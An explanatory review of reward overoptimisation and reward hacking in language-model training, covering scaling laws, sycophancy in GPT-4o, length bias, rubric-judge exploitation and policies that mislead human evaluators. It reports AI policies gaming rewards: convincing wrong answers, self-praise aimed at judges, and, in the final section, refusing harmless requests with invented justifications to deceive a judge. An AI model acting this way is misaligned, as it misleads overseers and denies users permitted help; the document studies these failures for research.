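One half of the argument uses the divergence $K$ from the starting policy to limit the gain in quality. In this model, the starting policy picks answers independently of their quality, so the quality of its answers is normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality then limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This limit is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

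The term with $M$ comes from the limited data. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ different answers and carries no information about any others, so their expected quality is average. The policy can at best choose the best of the relevant answers in the dataset, of which there are about $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, and here $N$ is about $2pM$.

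The paper shows that a policy can come close to this limit when the $M$ comparisons cover every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. These comparisons rank all the answers, so the policy can pick the best relevant one. The logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$, so for large datasets the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about 1.4. The same rate of growth holds when the labels are noisy.

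A logarithm inside a square root grows very slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 3{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{8.0}} \approx 1.25$$

A hundred times as much data therefore increases the gain by about 25%. Doubling the ceiling from its level at 3,000 comparisons would take 3,000 to the fourth power, or 81 trillion, comparisons. The hundredfold increase also justifies at most about 4.6 nats of extra divergence.

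The paper tested the part of the law that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it reached in best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks each formula explained for the smallest proxy.

| Growth with the number of comparisons | Variation explained |
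|---|---|
| Square root of ln M | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| Square root of M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out the two faster kinds of growth, but the choice between the two logarithmic formulas is less certain. The square-root formula fitted significantly better for the larger proxies, but plain ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. The 25% figure assumes a formula with no added constant, but the fitted curves include one. If that constant is negative, the percentage gain from more data is larger.

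The experiments tested only some of the cases the law covers. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 pairs per prompt, so they didn't test other ways of allocating the same number of labels. They also didn't train a policy. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers towards higher rewards, and neither could produce the kinds of answers that a policy discovers only through training.

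The theory also describes quality levelling off, rather than falling, as optimisation increases. In the proof, the proxy score is the expected quality of an answer given the comparisons, so an answer that appears in no comparison gets an average score. Optimising harder against this proxy never lowers expected quality. Actual reward models, however, can give very high scores to answers about which their data provide almost no information.

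### Whether a model can stand in for people

The main objection to these laws is that a model judged the quality of the outputs. An earlier experiment with human judges, run by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, best answers it. They trained several summarising policies with KL penalties of different strengths, which left the policies at different distances from the starting model, and had labellers compare their summaries with human-written ones. Labellers liked the summaries better after a little optimisation but less after more, although the reward model predicted further improvement. In the most heavily optimised policies, its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

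So the rise and fall is not an artefact of using a model as the judge. The human experiment provides much less evidence about the formulas, because it covered only one task, an early version of one reward model and a handful of policies. It can't show whether a curve for human judgements has the same shape as the gold model's, let alone the same coefficients.

The gold model may make optimisation look safer than it is. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the proxies shared an architecture and learned from similar text, so they may make the same errors. If a policy exploits a shared error, both scores rise and the result looks like an improvement. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, while Stiennon's labellers agreed on only 72% of pairs. The noisy labels in the 2026 experiments partly address this, but their errors were independent, whereas people often make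 the same mistake for the same reason.

The gold model could also exaggerate the fall in quality by giving low scores to some answers that people would have found acceptable. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores are least reliable for the strange answers produced by heavy optimisation. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the DPO experiments also showed a rise and fall when the summaries were judged by GPT-4, a different kind of evaluator.

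Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up can't capture this error. Even a gold model that imitated labellers perfectly would copy such choices and record a gain in quality where there was none. The published coefficients are therefore a poor guide for a developer deciding when to stop optimising. A better guide is a curve for the developer's own reward, with people who can check the answers judging samples from several points along it.

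## Recorded gaming of rewards learned from preferences

Reports of individual cases show what a policy is doing to earn its reward. Curves of average quality don't show this, although they can show when optimisation has gone too far. The earliest case reports come from the project that taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

### A robot hand and a game of Pong

In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. People compared short videos of its attempts, and a model of their choices supplied the reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evidence is a published video clip, without a measured success rate or a count of how often this happened. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators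 judge depth.

The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly. But the evaluators were wrong, so more comparisons of the same videos wouldn't have helped.

A failure in the Atari game Pong came instead from collecting preference labels only at the beginning of training. Christiano and colleagues computed the labels from the game's real score, so the labels were correct, but the reward model learned only part of what the score measures. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The failure showed in the real score. When the researchers collected comparisons throughout training, policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the real score.

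### Longer answers

Language models often write longer answers after preference training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained policies based on Llama-7B against reward models fitted to three sets of comparisons. They sorted the answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. They counted gains within a band as improvement in something other than length, and attributed the rest to the shift toward longer answers.

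The team also trained policies without any learned reward model. Their reward depended only on how close an answer $y$ came to a target length $L$, which they set between 120 and 250 tokens:

$$r(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Language models that simulate human annotators judged the quality of answers. The win rates below show how often these annotators preferred a trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

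| Source of comparisons | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: people's choices between answers | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack: votes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: automatically labelled conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Technical answers gained less from length partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

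The simulated annotators may favour long answers themselves, but this doesn't fully explain the last column. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but had a win rate of only 48%. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

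So these policies did improve by this measure, but the learned reward was barely more useful than a simple token count. The preference for length was much stronger in the reward models than in their training data. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would match people's choices only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72.

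Singhal and colleagues tried many remedies, and none worked on all three datasets. Penalising length or discarding long answers often stopped the policy from learning at all. A stronger KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with the ordinary trained policy. Balancing the Stack data so that long and short answers won equally often gave the best result. The policy trained this way wrote shorter answers than the starting model, 148 tokens on average, and beat the ordinary trained policy 57% of the time. But balancing the WebGPT data left the reward model barely better than guessing.

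### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's errors harder for people to spot. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could check people's judgements.

In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average. The policies started from models with about seven billion parameters.

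The team used three different rewards:

- For one question-answering policy, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments.
- For another, a general reward model learned from 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward was designed to mimic how people test programs, not learned from their preferences. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

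For the main results, 35 experienced readers judged the answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. Each task used 250 questions. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the policy before or after training, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgements.

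| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540).

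After training, the question-answering policies defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programming policy wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators found the programs hard to read and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

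As a control, the team trained policies using the true answers and full test sets as the reward. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The team also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked on a deliberately sabotaged model, but here it did little better than chance.

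Later work disputes how far these results apply to ordinary preference training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. The rerun didn't include human evaluators, but the policy no longer gamed the reward, so there was little reason to expect it to fool people.

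In the original paper, Wen and colleagues list the question, the options and the argument among the inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish real evidence from invented evidence, so it can only reward arguments that sound right. The human results are still good evidence that a policy trained on such a reward can fool people under time pressure, but weak evidence that a competent developer's training would have the same effect. The reported error rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current models.

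### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

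OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

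This can happen without any fault in the primary reward. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of primary reward | Weight of user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary reward still prefers the frank answer in the second row, but it no longer decides the result.

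OpenAI has not published the real weights or a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says that changes to memory and fresher training data may also have contributed. The thumbs-up reward therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it was the sole cause.

Before release, the update did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so the trial was poorly suited to finding the reward's errors. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later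 called that decision wrong.

After two days of monitoring the release, OpenAI was convinced that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

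People outside OpenAI could see the behaviour, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it, but the explanation of its cause comes only from the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. The investigation linked the chatbot's agreeableness to a wider effort to increase use. Those cases show why sycophancy can be serious, but they don't measure the effect of this reward or update.

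### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's models later developed a much less harmful habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company traced in more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes it mainly to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge.

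ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions could explain some of the difference, since they asked for playful language. To check the reward itself, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, but this figure doesn't show by how much. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was a model fitted to comparisons or a judge following instructions, so it may not have been learned from preferences.

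The habit then spread in two ways. The first was within reinforcement learning:

1. The policy wrote playful answers under the Nerdy instructions, and some happened to mention goblins.
2. The reward scored many of those answers higher, so training made them more likely.
3. The same network also writes answers without the Nerdy instructions, and goblins became more common there too.

OpenAI tracked the third step during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if mentions under Nerdy had grown from 2% of answers to 8%, mentions elsewhere might have grown from 0.02% to 0.08%. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but the algorithm did not confine its effects to them.

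The second way was through training data. Developers often collect a model's answers and train later models to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Answers containing goblins entered this data, so a later model could learn the habit without receiving the Nerdy reward. It would then write more such answers, some of which could enter the next dataset. OpenAI found many such answers in the data for GPT-5.5. It also found unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

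OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who had inferred the habit from that instruction the day before OpenAI published its account.

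The audit makes it quite clear that the reward encouraged these words. The explanation of how they spread is plausible but less certain, because OpenAI hasn't reported training the same model without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI measured word counts and didn't report any fall in the accuracy or usefulness of answers. A single mention of a goblin does little harm, so the case is better evidence of an unwanted side effect than of falling quality.

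### Why DeepSeek limited learned rewards

DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1's reasoning training because policies had exploited them in large runs. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining the reward models to keep up would have required much more computing and complicated the process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which would have given a policy a long time to find errors in a learned reward.

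For general questions, DeepSeek trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. To try to remove some known biases from the helpfulness data, it discarded pairs in which the judge's preference was weak and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

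Even so, DeepSeek recorded a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards only at the end of R1's final stage.

DeepSeek describes this as reward hacking, but the published graph is better evidence that training on this reward damaged the policy's programming ability. The helpfulness model was trained only on questions that don't involve reasoning, so the policy may have become better at answering those while getting worse at programming. To show reward hacking, DeepSeek would also need to show that the general answers earning higher rewards weren't more helpful.

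The final stage as a whole raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6, its score on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, and its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. These gains can't all be due to the preference rewards, because rule-based rewards for reasoning continued throughout the stage. Arena-Hard is also not a fully independent test, because DeepSeek used that benchmark's prompt format when it generated the helpfulness comparisons.

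### How often preference training fails

The cases differ in what went wrong and in who can confirm it.

| Case | What happened to quality | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | The policy didn't do the task | A published example |
| Pong | The policy avoided losing but didn't score | The game's real score |
| Longer answers | It rose, by much the same amount as with a length-only reward | Experiments with simulated annotators |
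| Wrong answers that convince people | Correctness barely changed, and people's judgements got worse | Human evaluators and answer keys, but a disputed training setup |
| GPT-4o | It fell, in OpenAI's judgement | Behaviour visible to users, but a company's account of the cause |
| Goblins | No reported fall, only a side effect on style | A company's audit |
| DeepSeek's helpfulness reward | Programming got worse | A company's graph of one run |

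The clearest language-model case is the fall in summary quality under heavy optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues measured with human labellers. The cases from deployed models are more realistic, but outsiders can't rerun the training with one reward removed.

Preference training has also worked in many cases, including tasks where success was easy to verify. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task, and the results nearly matched those of policies trained on the real reward. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, policies did slightly better on average than with the real reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more credit for early progress.

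Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. Policies trained on about 5,500 human comparisons improved substantially on most of them but failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training on the real score with a comparable algorithm, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking other cars before the policy could overtake them. For the backflip, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant result than under an hour of human feedback.

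Some evidence of success also comes from people using language models. In January 2025, R1 tied for first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for style, including length. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and its account describes withdrawing only the April update.

These examples don't show how often gaming happens. Developers rarely publish a report when a reward works, so a list of failures makes gaming look more common than it is. But some gaming goes unnoticed or takes a long time to trace, as the goblins did, and a high approval rating can't rule it out when people can't easily check the answers.

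## Recorded gaming of rubric and judge rewards

A policy can earn undeserved credit from a rubric in two ways. The judge may credit something that isn't in the answer, or the rubric may omit something that matters, so that even a perfect judge gives a poor answer full marks. For example, an answer to the bicarbonate question might get the dose, the working and the reason right, then add a page of doubtful advice that no criterion covers. A better judge gives less false credit but can't fill gaps in the rubric.

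### How much new credit is undeserved

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published experiments that separate these two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120B, which had been the stronger judge in their earlier tests. Every 25 steps, their panel of three frontier models marked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. The panel's marks never affected training. Since the answers and rubrics were the same, any gap between the judge's reward and the panel's came from how they marked.

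To see what training was adding, the team looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects unanimously:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

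Suppose the judge newly credits an answer to the bicarbonate question for explaining the partial dose (weight 3) and showing the working (weight 2). The panel accepts the credit for the working, but all three of its models reject the credit for the explanation. The exploitation rate is then 3/5, or 60%. A safe dose that the judge had already credited 25 steps earlier doesn't count.

| Field | Judge in training | Exploitation rate |
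|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation but did not end it. Using a larger policy made little difference. When the team repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger policies higher marks overall.

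The rate covers only new credit from the judge, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's reward was undeserved. It can also rise without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. If the judge is inconsistent about a criterion from one checkpoint to the next, the credit counts as new each time it returns. Such reversals probably make up a larger share of new credit once a policy stops making real progress. But the unanimity rule makes the rate conservative, since credit that only two of the three models reject doesn't count.

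The gap between the two rewards is simpler evidence of gaming. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the judge's reward rose throughout, while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36.

The team also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120B |
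|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports that the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores it lists give 19%. The policy still finished well above its starting score, so training against the weak judge did improve the answers by this measure. The harm came from training too long, and the judge's own reward gave no reason to stop earlier. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the detail.

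### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each error, and the team grouped these explanations into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented and use the bicarbonate question.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
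|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives a first dose and says when to repeat the blood test | A dose, but nothing about a blood test |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains that correcting the whole deficit quickly can cause harm | "Start with a partial dose", with no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Warns that bicarbonate can lower potassium | "Monitor the patient closely" |

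The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting a criterion that required two parts when the answer had only one. The judges' instructions already required every part to be met, so a clearer instruction might not help much.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of marking against rubrics, not the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but their method would tend to make the judges look alike. GPT-5.4 described every case, and its prompt required each sentence to begin by stating that the judge had failed. Its descriptions therefore couldn't record errors by the panel, which included GPT-5.4.

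### Answers that praise themselves

Some policies write text that steers the judge, which goes further than omissions a careless judge might overlook. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes this in early attempts to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The policy began adding statements that its answer was perfect and followed every instruction, and the judge gave credit because of them.

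The researchers trained the judge on marks by human experts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric. The answer had to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and it had to be complete, not cut off. When they removed these criteria, the self-praise and overlong answers came back. *AdvancedIF* reports that the criteria fully solved the problem, but supports this with examples, not counts.

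The final policy improved from 51.4% to 58.1% on the paper's own benchmark, which o3-mini graded. On IFEval, which uses programs for grading, it went from 89.9% to 90.0%. The high starting score on IFEval left little room for improvement, so that result neither confirms nor disproves the gain on the paper's benchmark.

A policy can find such weaknesses without being directed to them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser for a self-improving agent learned to copy keywords that its judge rewarded, although nothing in its record of earlier changes had drawn attention to them. Copying the keywords was an easier way to score than being more precise.

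### When the rubric leaves out what matters

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a rubric can reward bad answers. The rubric may omit an essential criterion. In the paper's example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and still gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. A criterion may also be too vague, so that an answer can meet its wording but not its purpose. For instance, a criterion that asks for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain will let a wrong definition pass. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines medical benchmarks, lists missing criteria and being "hackable", or easy to game, as separate faults of a rubric.

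Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120B, the run with the fewest judge errors to exploit. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The verdicts often conflicted on the same prompt, which those two percentages don't show. Both methods produced a winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these (70%), the rubric favoured the trained policy while the rubric-free judges favoured the untrained model.

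The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last two columns show the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Medical prompts, untrained | Medical prompts, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
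| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

A better judge still reduced the fall in the overall rating. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

However, the instructions for the rubric-free judges favored shorter answers. They asked the judges to rate concision and relevance, and to score an answer that lists many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness scale also counted errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's (5,778 characters against 2,086). An answer three times as long would lose marks for correctness even if the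 same proportion of its claims were true.

That seems to be roughly what happened. In a separate analysis, answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher. The policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it said more. Extra false statements can still harm a patient who reads them, even if each claim is no less likely to be true. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so it is unknown how many would share the rubric-free judges' preference.

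### Criteria that ask for more and criteria that ask for less

Mahmoud and colleagues base their proposed explanation on a distinction between presence-based and absence-based criteria. A presence-based criterion requires the answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list, while an absence-based criterion requires it to avoid something, such as a false claim or an invented detail. The type depends on the wording. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) classes "correctly states that X" as presence-based because the judge has to look for one particular fact, and "contains no errors" as absence-based because the judge has to check everything.

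A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics into these types. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Some imbalance is to be expected, since a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way it might be wrong, bloated or off topic.

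With weights like these, adding material usually raises the score, because each new fact may satisfy a criterion and few criteria subtract points if it is irrelevant or false. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives two medical examples. The policy loses no points for burying the decision under material nobody asked for, or for recommending a needless high-risk test, if no criterion forbids it.

Training changed the answers in the way this account predicts:

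| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Disclaimers improved most, and they are easy to add, because the same sentence about consulting a healthcare provider fits almost any medical question.

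Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, which rules out the explanation that some prompts invite both long answers and many errors. Satisfying presence-based criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53), while satisfying absence-based criteria had no relation to length. But because many things change together during training, this correlational evidence can't establish that the weights caused the other changes.

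Some of the team's results suggest that the weights aren't the only cause. The two medical runs used identical rubrics, but answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times with gpt-oss-120B, so the judge must also have mattered. The paper describes the milder effects on HealthBench as consistent with that benchmark's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free ratings, because the policy hadn't trained on them and the rubric-free judges didn't see them.

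As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a direct test, which is to train again with more weight on absence-based criteria and everything else unchanged. The closest existing result counts against this change, since Li and colleagues' policy scored higher on HealthBench when they trained it without penalties. But HealthBench mostly rewards content, so it may be a poor measure of what penalties are meant to protect.

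### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They used gpt-oss-120B as a reference judge that scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. Some learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference. The team trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

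Every policy trained with a judge that scored directly ended up gaming its reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

With judges of four and eight billion parameters that reasoned before judging, the reference judge's scores also kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference before policy training, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

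| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policy's final score from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained without the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

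A judge's agreement on fixed answers was almost useless for predicting the outcome of training. Training with the highest-agreement judge produced policies that gamed the reward, while the reference judge gave very high ratings to policies trained with the lowest-agreement judge.

The high ratings were also undeserved. The researchers read answers from one of the highest-scoring policies and found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge as well. It refused harmless requests, invented a justification for refusing and added text assuring the reader that the response was correct. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected followed this pattern. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against this behaviour, but it still gave the answers high scores.

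The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, has GPT-4.1 compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On its creative writing questions, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1% on the harder general questions. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, also used deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions. The deception was less effective in the policies based on Qwen models, which scored much lower on the benchmark.

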